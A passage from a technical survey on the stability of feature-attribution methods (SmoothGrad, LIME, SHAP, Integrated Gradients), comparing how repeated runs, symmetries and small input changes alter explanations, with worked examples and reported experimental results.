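$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The perturbations can be large, and the user chooses their distribution. If they are Gaussian with standard deviation $r$ in each feature, expanding the square and integrating by parts gives

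$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, x) = \mathrm{INFD}_{\min} + r^2\,\|\phi - \nabla f_r(x)\|^2$$

So the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient of the model blurred with $\sigma = r$, which is what SmoothGrad estimates. The original gradient is best only in the limit of tiny perturbations. As $\sigma$ rises from zero, we expect infidelity to fall until $\sigma$ is close to $r$ and then rise. The initial fall fits Yeh and colleagues' finding that modest smoothing lowers infidelity, although they did not use these simple Gaussian perturbations.

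Both results can therefore be true. Smoothing to gain stability reduces faithfulness if the right answer is the slope at the input, but if the right answer is the best linear prediction over a distance $r$, smoothing over distances up to about $r$ improves faithfulness and smoothing over longer ones reduces it.

In the threshold example, which slope better predicts the change in output depends on the step size. At $x = 0$, a step of 0.1 raises the output by 0.5. The original slope predicts a rise of 2.5, and the smoothed slope with $\sigma = 0.1$ predicts 0.39. For a step of 0.001, the output rises by 0.025, which the original slope predicts correctly, while the smoothed slope predicts 0.004. Infidelity measured over large steps would therefore be lower for the smoothed slope, even though smoothing hides how abrupt the threshold is.

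### SmoothGrad and LIME

The same calculation connects SmoothGrad to LIME. Suppose LIME skips its binning step, draws inputs $x + \epsilon$ from the same Gaussian distribution, gives them equal weight and fits a linear model by least squares without a penalty. With unlimited samples, its coefficients are

$$w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\, f(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla f_\sigma(x)$$

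This continuous version of LIME converges to the same attribution as SmoothGrad, so it also has the $L/\sigma$ stability bound. Ordinary LIME lacks that guarantee on tabular data because it bins the features.

The two methods still need very different numbers of samples, because each gradient provides a value for every feature while each output provides a single number. An unpenalised regression on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coefficients and needs at least that many samples, which is one reason to group pixels into patches. Because of the equivalence, matching maps from the two methods at the same $\sigma$ do not show that the blurred model is a good description of the original.

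### What lower infidelity is worth

Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about smoothing. The first is that the maximum sensitivity of a smoothed attribution is at most the average maximum sensitivity of the original attribution over the surrounding inputs. Smoothing can still increase sensitivity at some inputs. For example, at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold, moving the input by up to 0.01 changes the original slope by at most 0.008 but can change the smoothed slope by 0.23.

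The second theorem states that infidelity after smoothing is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity nearby. $C_1$ is small when the model's own responses vary much less between neighbouring inputs than the errors of the attribution, and $C_2$ is small when those errors have opposite signs and cancel. The theorem guarantees an improvement on that average only when the fraction is below 1. With $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6. The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the bound is positive only for $C_1$ below $1/4$.

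In their experiments, smoothing the gradient on handwritten digits cut maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where sensitivity halved but infidelity only fell from 0.25 to 0.24, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where infidelity fell by about an eighth and sensitivity didn't change.

A small study with 16 people tested whether lower infidelity helps users. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied on the image and another on the caption, and participants used attributions to work out which half a model relied on. Smoothing the gradient reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy was 88% with the attribution that minimised infidelity for this task. That attribution had an advantage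 because its perturbations removed one half of the picture at a time, and participants had to tell the same two halves apart.

Low sensitivity alone would be a poor target, because a constant attribution minimises sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues warn. Heavy smoothing pushes attributions towards a constant. If the output is a probability, no slope of $f_\sigma$ can exceed $0.4/\sigma$, so every score goes to zero as the noise grows. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes the same danger for any method that simply minimises sensitivity.

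### Noise that leaves the data range

All these averages include the model's behaviour on noisy inputs, some of which could not occur. Zhou and colleagues applied SmoothGrad with 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 50 noisy copies of each. For every photograph, the noise produced some impossible pixel values, darker than black or brighter than white. These made up 12.6% of all the noisy values, and using more copies would not lower that share.

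Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, based on its distance from the nearest end of the range:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min},\; x_{\max} - x_i)}{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)}$$

where $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function and $c$ is a confidence level, usually 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets $\sigma = 0.22$ and a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets $\sigma = 0.04$. At most 2.5% of a pixel's noisy values then leave the range.

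Zhou and colleagues report cleaner maps, but the method introduces a new distortion. A pure black or white pixel gets no noise of its own, so the method doesn't smooth the model's response to that pixel's brightness. The filter passes different frequencies for bright, grey and dark pixels, so two pixels can get different scores just because their brightness differs. The noisy images can also be unrealistic even though their pixel values stay within the valid range. The network may never have seen anything like a photograph covered in grey static during training.

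### Smoothing the weights along a path

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* regularizes without adding noise. Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a line from a baseline to the input. At each step it divides the change in the output among the features with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. These are the most even weights that still favour features with large gradients by a required amount. A high temperature makes them nearly equal, and a low one gives almost everything to the feature with the largest gradient.

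The paper splits the change in an attribution into two parts. The model-response part comes from the change in how the output grows along the path, and its bound doesn't depend on $\tau$. The weight-variation part comes from gradient changes that redistribute credit, and its bound is proportional to $1/\tau$. A larger $\tau$ therefore directly limits the effect of erratic gradients, but according to the paper, gradient changes also carry information about which features matter. The paper has no formula for the best $\tau$ because the Lipschitz constants in the bounds are too hard to calculate for deep networks, so its choice of $\tau = 3$ is based on experiments.

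The new method distorts attributions even for a linear model. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients returns $(3, 1)$. The new method returns $(3.74, 0.26)$ with $\tau = 3$ and $(2.08, 1.92)$ with $\tau = 100$. For $3x_1$ alone, it gives the unused second feature a score of 0.14 with $\tau = 3$. Its weights are never negative, so a feature that lowers the output can still get a positive score. Multiplying the model's output by 10 multiplies the squared gradients by 100, so a value of $\tau$ that suits one model may not suit another.

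The paper reports attributions about 47 times as stable on average as the next-best method's, with an average lead of 0.44% on three fidelity tests. Those tests use only the ranking of the features, as the paper says, so they cannot detect flattening. If two features have squared gradients of 0.03 and 0.01, their weights at $\tau = 3$ are 0.502 and 0.498. The weights are in the correct order and would barely move if the gradients changed, but the threefold difference has nearly disappeared. The paper also finds that the weights concentrate on fewer features where the output changes quickly, so flattening is unlikely to explain the whole gain in stability.

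### What a certificate guarantees

Averaging over noise can also provide a certificate, a proven limit on how much any small change to the input can alter the attribution. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) certified a sparsified version of SmoothGrad. Gradients can be arbitrarily large, which makes their average hard to bound. Sparsifying replaces them with bounded values, for example 1 for the highest-scoring pixels and 0 for the rest.

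Later work certifies individual pixels for any attribution method. The program computes the map for many noisy copies of the image and counts how often a pixel ranks among the most important. If the true share is $q > \tfrac12$, the pixel keeps its majority for every image within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $q = 0.9$, this distance is 0.32.

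The certificate covers every change within its radius, but a radius of 0.32 is small. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows a change of only about 0.2 intensity levels if all values change equally. The random shifts of 8 levels in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment amount to a distance of about 12. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the map for the original image.

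Other certificates called "stability" concern the prediction. The model receives only the features that an attribution selects. Hard stability means that revealing additional features, up to a given number, never changes the prediction. Proofs of hard stability have relied on smoothing the model first, and they give conservative limits. Soft stability is the share of random additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Sampling can estimate this share for any model, and 150 samples give an estimate within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence.

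| Certificate | What can change | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level | the input, within a set distance | the majority vote still marks the pixel as important |
| Hard stability | the revealed features, up to a set number of additions | the prediction stays the same every time |
| Soft stability | the revealed features, up to a set number of random additions | the prediction stays the same in an estimated share of cases |

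The two stability certificates do not limit how far the scores can move when the input changes. A doctor needs the pixel-level certificate to know whether a slightly different scan would produce the same heatmap, and one of the stability certificates to know whether the marked region is enough to support the diagnosis.

A useless explanation can pass either kind of test. If a method marks the same pixels in every image, those pixels receive every vote and keep their majority however much the input changes. A selection that includes every feature has perfect hard and soft stability because there are no features left to reveal.

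## Experiments that leave the model's behaviour unchanged

The method's contribution to a change in the attribution is easiest to measure when the model cannot have contributed. Researchers either run the method repeatedly on one model and one input, or transform the input in a way that provably leaves the output the same. Any change in the attribution then comes from the method. The change may be an error, or the method may have computed a different quantity the second time.

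### Repeating LIME

LIME estimates its coefficients from randomly altered inputs, so each run uses different data. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 100 times on single inputs. For one newsgroup post, LIME selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time, but on synthetic data the selected features changed from run to run.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times, each time using 1,000 altered inputs to select five features. Only three features appeared consistently.

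LIME often picks features one at a time. At each step it takes the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the output that the surrogate does not yet explain. If two features are close, a new random sample can reverse their order, and later picks may change as well. S-LIME, the paper's remedy, tests for this before accepting a feature. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates, estimated from $n$ altered inputs. S-LIME accepts the leader if

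$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}}$$

Here $s^2/n$ is the sampling variance of the gap $\hat c_1 - \hat c_2$, and the factor of 2 allows for the sampling error of a repeat run. With $Z_\alpha = 1.645$, a repeat run should choose the same leader at least 95% of the time. If the gap is too small, S-LIME starts again with about $2 s^2 Z_\alpha^2 / (\hat c_1 - \hat c_2)^2$ inputs. For $s = 0.5$ and a gap of 0.02, that is about 3,400 inputs, and halving the gap raises it to about 13,500. No sample is large enough to separate two exactly tied features, so the user sets an upper limit on the number of inputs.

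The table gives the average Jaccard index over all pairs among 20 runs. The index is the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. The sepsis model is a recurrent network that takes 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 features.

| Features compared | LIME, tumour | S-LIME, tumour | LIME, sepsis patient | S-LIME, sepsis patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
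| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

S-LIME could use up to 10,000 altered inputs for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient. The fifth feature in the tumour's explanation still varied because two measurements have nearly the same local effect.

### Other methods and their settings

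Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, ran six methods three times each on systems that detect malware, malicious PDF files and vulnerable code. They compared the top 10 features from each run, or the top 50 for the system with the largest inputs. The three deterministic methods gave the same top features in every run. These were the gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a regression method designed for security data, rely on random sampling, and their average overlap between runs never exceeded 0.48.

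On the system with the largest inputs, the overlap for the sampling methods was 0.04 or less. Some of these inputs have more than 500,000 features, and LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies of each input. With so few samples, many different sets of regression coefficients can fit the data equally well, so the near-zero overlap reflects the sample size more than the methods' capabilities. On the PDF detector, which has 135 features, LIME's overlap was 0.45, compared with an average of 0.07 for two random top-10 lists.

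In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and changed one setting at a time while keeping the network and image the same. One of their methods, Sliding Patch, covers one square of the picture at a time and records how far the class score falls. Its heatmaps depended heavily on the size of the square. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares up to 29 pixels wide gave a blank map because covering so little of the ball barely changed the score. Covering a square 5 pixels wide is a different intervention from covering one 53 pixels wide, so this variation isn't simply noise.

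Bansal and colleagues found that, for LIME, changing the number of image segments moved one measure of accuracy 130 times as much as changing the random seed. But they averaged the measure over all the photographs before making this comparison. Averaging cancels most of the random variation between seeds but not the effect of the number of segments, so the ratio for a single photograph could be far smaller.

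Several methods varied less on networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels. Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small blur that removes the network's prediction, produced maps that were 1.22 times as consistent across random starting points on those networks. LIME showed no consistent gain. The network stayed the same within each comparison, so the variation came from the method, but the amount depended on the network. For example, SmoothGrad's random error is larger for a network whose gradient varies more. A method's result in a repeat test on one model may therefore not hold for another model.

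These studies date from 2019 to 2021 and are now mostly of historical interest because their figures reflect the models and sample sizes of that time. The problem they measured still appears in recent work on SHAP.

### Repeated runs of SHAP

SHAP usually fills in withheld features from a random sample of training rows called the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the attributions change with a new background. They used backgrounds of 100 rows, a common choice in SHAP's own tutorials, and tested five types of model on four datasets.

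Their protocol uses two random seeds, one for training the model and one for drawing the background. They hold one seed fixed, vary the other across five values, and compare all ten pairs of runs for each test case. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and new backgrounds caused more on the two large ones.

Kernel SHAP also randomly samples subsets of features, a step the background seed does not control, and the researchers caution that they did not fully isolate its effect. On the three datasets with ten features or fewer, however, each run covered every subset, so the background should account for the variation. German Credit, a set of 988 loan applicants, has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, of which each run used at most 1,024. When the researchers used every training row as the background, disagreement disappeared on the diabetes data, but for two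 neural networks on German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still had different top-three features, probably because of subset sampling.

A raw distance between two attributions is hard to judge, so Hwang and colleagues compare it with random baselines. For the ordinary Euclidean distance, the baseline spreads a fixed total of credit $T$ at random over the features, with an average share $m_i$ going to feature $i$. The root-mean-square distance between two such vectors is

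$$T\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Big(1-\sum_i m_i^2\Big)}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means less randomness. They set $T = 0.4$, give a leading group of features 60% to 80% of the credit on average, and try a range of values for $\kappa$. With ten features and a leading group of three, the result ranges from 0.125 to 0.21, and they count a distance as large if it exceeds the lowest value.

For rankings, the baseline shuffles a common order. Each pair of features in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a shuffled ranking by a factor between 0.3 and 0.5. The threshold is again the lowest average distance across that range of factors.

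The next table shows the share of pairs of runs with random backgrounds that disagreed for an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The Give Me Some Credit dataset contains 45,000 borrowers.

| Dataset | Euclidean distance above baseline | Top-three set above baseline | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0% | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 0% | 24% | not reported |
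| Give Me Some Credit | 0% | 49% | 43% |

Euclidean distance and top-three overlap give different results when many features have similar scores. Suppose one run gives six features the scores 0.012, 0.011, 0.010, 0.009, 0.008 and 0.007, and the next run gives the same scores in reverse order. The Euclidean distance between the runs is 0.008, far below the threshold of 0.125, but the two top-three lists have no feature in common.

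Some of the contrast between 0% and 49% comes from the baselines, which make the Euclidean threshold much harder to exceed than the ranking threshold. The Euclidean threshold is based on a total credit of 0.4 for every case. If all the credit for a prediction is a single score of 0.08, moving it to another feature produces a distance of 0.11, which is below the threshold. Replacing one of the top three features is enough to exceed the ranking threshold. The 43% in the last column doesn't depend on a baseline, so it is better evidence that the instability can matter to someone who reads only the first reason on the list.

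One German Credit applicant had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk. In one run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. This is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. But confident predictions did not always have stable rankings, and on Give Me Some Credit their rankings sometimes varied more than those for uncertain predictions.

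Larger backgrounds make attributions more stable but require more computation. With 1,600 rows instead of 100, the share of pairs with different top-three sets on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. Even with 100 rows, explaining the 9,000 test cases a single time took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU. Compress Then Explain, a newer way of choosing representative rows, reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 43% to 32%, but slightly increased it on the two small datasets.

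Summarising the training data with the centres of 100 clusters made repeated runs agree much more closely. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the resulting top-three lists differed from the list based on the full training data, compared with 6% with 100 random rows. The researchers do not call this difference an error, because a different background defines different Shapley values. The same argument applies to random backgrounds. Each sample of 100 rows has its own exact Shapley values, so the run-to-run variation is sampling error only if the user wants the values for the whole training set.

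Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. Doing so for the German Credit applicant would have shown that none of the six listed reasons ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

### A constant shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input and the network together so that the two changes cancel. They added a constant vector $m$ to every input and corrected the bias of each unit in the first layer:

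$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^\top(x+m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1$$

Each unit receives the same total as before, and the rest of the network is unchanged. In the main example, the original network takes images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the copy takes the same images with values from −1 to 0. The two networks give the same output for every digit.

The gradient also stays the same. Multiplying the gradient by the input fails the test, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. For example, let $f_1 = 3x_1 + x_2$ be a model with two input pixels, and let the input be $(0, 1)$, a black pixel and a white one. The output is 1, and both methods give the scores $(0, 1)$. After a shift of −1, the input is $(-1, 0)$, the model is $f_2 = 3x_1 + x_2 + 4$, and the output is still 1. Both methods now give $(-3, 0)$, which moves all the credit from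 the white pixel to the black one.

A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that the baseline is part of the definition of what the scores measure, so both results are correct. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The white pixel raised the output by 1 compared with an all-black picture, and the black pixel lowered it by 3 compared with an all-white one. Hwang and colleagues likewise treat the background in SHAP as part of the definition of the target. If the user shifts the baseline by the same constant $m$ as the data, Integrated Gradients gives identical scores for any $m$, because neither $x - x'$ nor the network's response along the path changes.

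Kindermans and colleagues confirmed part of this. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a black image in whichever encoding the network used. It failed when they added a checkerboard pattern to every picture, because their baseline remained plain black. They also used a hand-drawn cat to build a shift that made a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, was the only attribution method to withstand this.

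The reply defends the formula, but in practice a heatmap doesn't show its baseline, and a default of zeros can mean black, white or grey depending on the pixel scaling. The experiment also doesn't show that the calculation is ill-conditioned, since a shift of 1 is the full range of a pixel. The method computed a different quantity from the one the user had in mind, so smoothing would not help. When Kindermans and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of the failing methods, it failed as well.

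### Networks with exact symmetries

Some networks give exactly the same output when a user rearranges the input in a particular way. A graph network that classifies molecules can ignore the order in which a file lists the atoms. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, used such networks to test attribution methods. If a rearrangement $g$ never changes the output, each score should move with its feature, so that $\phi(gx) = g\,\phi(x)$. This property is called equivariance. Their measure is the average cosine similarity between the two sides over all the rearrangements in the group $\mathcal{G}$:

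$$\mathrm{Equiv}(\phi, x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \cos\big(\phi(gx),\; g\,\phi(x)\big)$$

A score of 1 means that the attribution respects the symmetry perfectly.

They prove that the gradient always scores 1 when the symmetry only reorders features. Integrated Gradients and methods that replace one feature at a time also score 1 if the reordering leaves the baseline unchanged, as it does when the baseline is a uniform image. In the earlier example $x_1 x_2$, swapping the features changes neither the output nor the input $(1, 1)$, so the two features should have equal scores, as they do with baseline $(0, 0)$. With baseline $(1, 0)$, the scores are $(0, 1)$ before and after the swap, although the swap should change them to $(1, 0)$. The cosine similarity is 1 when the features are left in place and 0 when they are swapped, so the measure is 0.5. This failure again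 comes from the question, because the baseline treats the two features differently.

Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, which both use random baselines, failed the test in experiments on electrocardiograms, molecules, three-dimensional shapes and images. Gradient SHAP gave clearly different maps for a picture of a T-shirt and a shifted copy, even though the network assigned both exactly the same probability. Some of this difference is run-to-run variation, since new random baselines would change the map even for an identical picture. If the symmetry leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged, averaging over more baselines should bring the score closer to 1.

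The test requires exact symmetry. Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained convolutional networks on shifted copies of their data, which made the predictions almost unaffected by shifts. Feature attributions for these networks scored much lower. In another network, the predictions remained almost invariant throughout training while the gradient's equivariance broke down. This can happen because, as in the ripple example, a tiny difference in output allows a large difference in slope. When the outputs are only nearly equal, the network may again be responsible for the change in the attribution.

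### Repeatable and still wrong

A user can make LIME pass any test that reruns it on the same input by fixing its random seed. Every run then draws the same altered inputs and returns the same scores, with the same sampling errors. If two features are nearly identical, the regression is still ill-conditioned.

Deterministic methods pass without any such trick, but some still perform poorly on other tests. Warnecke and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features and measured how much of the original prediction remained, so a lower figure is better. On the system that detects vulnerable code, the gradient scored 0.86 and LIME 0.57, although the gradient gave identical results in every run and LIME's top features overlapped by only 0.45 between runs. The removal test suits LIME better than the gradient, which measures the effect of very small changes. Still, a user who chose the more repeatable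 method would have chosen the worse one for this purpose.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a formula whose slopes are known:

$$f(x) = 5x_5 + 5.2x_4 + 20(x_3 - 0.05)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$$

At the input $(0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, S-LIME chose the same top two features in all 20 runs. The paper gives $x_3$ and $x_1$ as the correct pair, but differentiating the formula gives slopes of 10.9 for $x_1$ and 11.3 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should come second. The agreement score is 1.00 whether S-LIME chose $x_1$ or $x_2$.

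Zhang and colleagues found a more serious example in their synthetic data. A decision tree divided the data into six regions using the first three of eight features, and each region had its own linear rule. For several regions, LIME mainly selected the features that divide the data instead of those in the local rule. The correct answers come from the rules that generated the data, and the random forest might have learned different ones. But when the researchers narrowed LIME's sampling to a tenth of its default width in one region, LIME selected the three features in that region's rule for the same forest. Drawing more samples at the default width would have made the original answer more repeatable but no more local.

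Tests based on exact symmetries also fail to detect ill-conditioning. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, swapping two nearly equal features changed the gradient a hundred times as much as the Shapley values. But under both methods the attributions swapped exactly as the features did, so both get a perfect equivariance score.

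## Experiments that make small changes to the input

Most of the evidence for unstable attributions comes from experiments that change an input slightly and compare the attributions before and after. Unlike an exact symmetry, such a change can also alter the model's behaviour.

### Two early studies

Ghorbani and colleagues used the random noise that left fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place only as a baseline. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those on a reference image. For each of 512 photographs, they also searched for the change that most disrupted the attribution without changing the network's label or altering any pixel by more than a set limit. These changes disrupted the attributions far more than random noise did. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one of them moved the focus of the attribution map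 to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

Random noise changed the maps less than the 30% figure suggests. The top 1,000 pixels are about 2% of a picture, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top pixels. The noise also left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact and rearranged the scores locally.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the largest local Lipschitz ratio. They used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests on several tabular datasets, and compared seven methods on a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. LIME was the most sensitive method on the digits, and methods that query the model with altered inputs were generally less stable than gradient-based methods. For one digit, ordinary Gaussian noise barely changed the predicted probability but greatly changed the maps from LIME and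 from occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time.

The searches were short, with 200 evaluations per input for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, so the true worst ratios may be higher. But LIME and SHAP sample randomly, which alone can make the ratio large when the distance is tiny. A random forest's output jumps wherever a tree splits, and a correct attribution may have to jump with it. In a two-dimensional example, LIME and SHAP were both stable for a linear classifier and variable for a neural network, which suggests that the model accounts for some of the variation.

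### Worst-case and random changes

Ghorbani and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a search does so much more damage than noise. Let the score be $g(w^\top x)$, where $w$ has length 1. If the input changes by $\delta$, the gradient changes by a proportion of about

$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta$$

Suppose each feature can move by at most $\epsilon$. With random signs, most of the terms in $w^\top\delta$ cancel and its typical size is $\epsilon$. A search can find the change whose signs match those of the weights, which gives $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights are equal in size, this is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image is 388 times the typical size with random signs.

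The model explains how the effect can grow with the number of features, but not why the maps looked different. Its gradient always points along $w$, so a change in the input multiplies every score by the same number. Ghorbani and colleagues divided each map by its total before comparing, which removes that factor, so the model is perfectly stable by their measure. The ranking of the features can change only if a network curves in more than one direction.

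Influence functions were also more sensitive to worst-case changes than to random ones. On a task with roses and sunflowers, after a worst-case change of 8 intensity levels, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average, and the ranking of all training images became essentially uncorrelated with the original. Random changes of about 10 levels reduced the rank correlation only to 0.8.

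A worst-case result shows that some nearby input has a very different attribution. That is enough to refute a guarantee of stability, and it matters when somebody has a motive to find such an input. It does not measure how often a scanner or camera would produce one. Testing random changes can estimate that frequency if the changes resemble the noise in actual use, but it may miss the worst input.

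*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) measures the average change in attributions under small random noise and converts it into a score, where 1 means no change. Methods whose attributions vary sharply with the input score lower, so even an exact gradient scores badly on a strongly curved model. Averaging makes the measure more relevant to everyday use, but it doesn't show whether the model or the method caused the change.

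Holding the label fixed also doesn't show whether the model or the method caused the attribution to change. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the attribution fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest. The two were typically close to perpendicular, so a search can usually change the attribution a great deal while keeping the label. The curvature bound implies that all of this change comes from the network when the attribution is an exact gradient, but with LIME it could come from the network, the random samples or a new division of the picture into segments.

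Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether a robust explanation is desirable when the model is not robust. They accept that an engineer tracing an error may want to see every influence, including unstable ones. But they argue that someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may need an explanation more robust than the model.

### Dividing by the model's own change

The relative stability measures of Agarwal and colleagues attempt to allow for the model's response. Each one takes the largest value of the following ratio over altered inputs $x'$ with the same predicted label:

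$$\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max(D,\ \epsilon_{\min})}$$

The division inside the norm is feature by feature, so the numerator measures proportional changes in the scores. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A higher ratio means less stability. The three measures differ only in $D$. Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the input and $h(x)$ is its vector of logits.

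| Measure | $D$ |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | $\left\lVert (x-x')/x \right\rVert$ |
| Relative representation stability | $\left\lVert (\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}(x'))/\mathcal{L}(x) \right\rVert$ |
| Relative output stability | $\left\lVert h(x)-h(x') \right\rVert$ |

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, $u = 50(x_1 - x_2)$, and its logit is $u^2 - 0.5$. It approves when the logit is positive. The gradient is $(100u, -100u)$. If the input moves from $(1.00, 0.98)$ to $(1.01, 0.98)$, the decision is still "approve", but $u$ rises from 1 to 1.5 and the gradient changes from $(100, -100)$ to $(150, -150)$. Each score grows by 50% in magnitude, so the numerator is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.71$.

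| Compared with | Before | After | $D$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1.00, 0.98) | (1.01, 0.98) | 0.01 | 71 |
| Hidden unit | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Logit | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.57 |

The attribution changed far more than the input, but it was steady relative to the representation because the hidden unit and both scores grew by the same proportion. The instability therefore comes from the model's sensitivity rather than the method, as the comparison with the representation correctly indicates.

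But accounting for changes in the representation can also hide unstable attributions. Suppose we add a second hidden unit, $10(x_1 - 0.999)$, that has no effect on the output. The predictions and attributions stay the same, but the unit rises from 0.01 to 0.11 when the input changes. This tenfold increase raises $D$ to about 10 and cuts the ratio from 1.4 to 0.07.

Relative output stability can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In the earlier model that returns the input's distance from the origin, moving along a circle rotates the gradient while the output stays constant. $D$ is then zero, and the ratio becomes very large even though the gradient is exact at every point. The measure therefore counts the model's curvature as a fault in the method. All three measures also fail when an attribution score is zero, because $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents only the ratio's denominator from being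 zero. For example, the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ contains a zero wherever it exists, so the numerator is undefined.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the measures to logistic regressions and small neural networks on three datasets about credit, bail and income. They took 100 test cases from each dataset and made 50 altered copies of each case. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigned random scores. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable relative to the representation and output, by an average of 12.7%.

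For every method, the median ratio was lower when they compared attributions with the input than with the representation or output. The numerator is the same in all three ratios, so the difference must come mainly from $D$. The hidden representation probably changed by a smaller proportion than the input did, unlike in the worked example. Allowing for the model's response therefore made the attributions look less stable. Some of this effect may come from measuring change as a percentage, because slight noise can change an input value close to zero by a very large percentage.

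### Counting only unchanged predictions

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) compared attributions only when changing the image left the network's top class the same. They tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME on four networks, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a set of everyday scenes. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it by half, added noise or compressed it as a JPEG. Some of these changes are not small, such as the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 38 intensity levels.

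Their score is the average of three measures. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps. Rank correlation compares the order of all the attribution values, and top-100 overlap compares the 100 highest. Grad-CAM came first for every combination of network and dataset, followed on each dataset by Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME.

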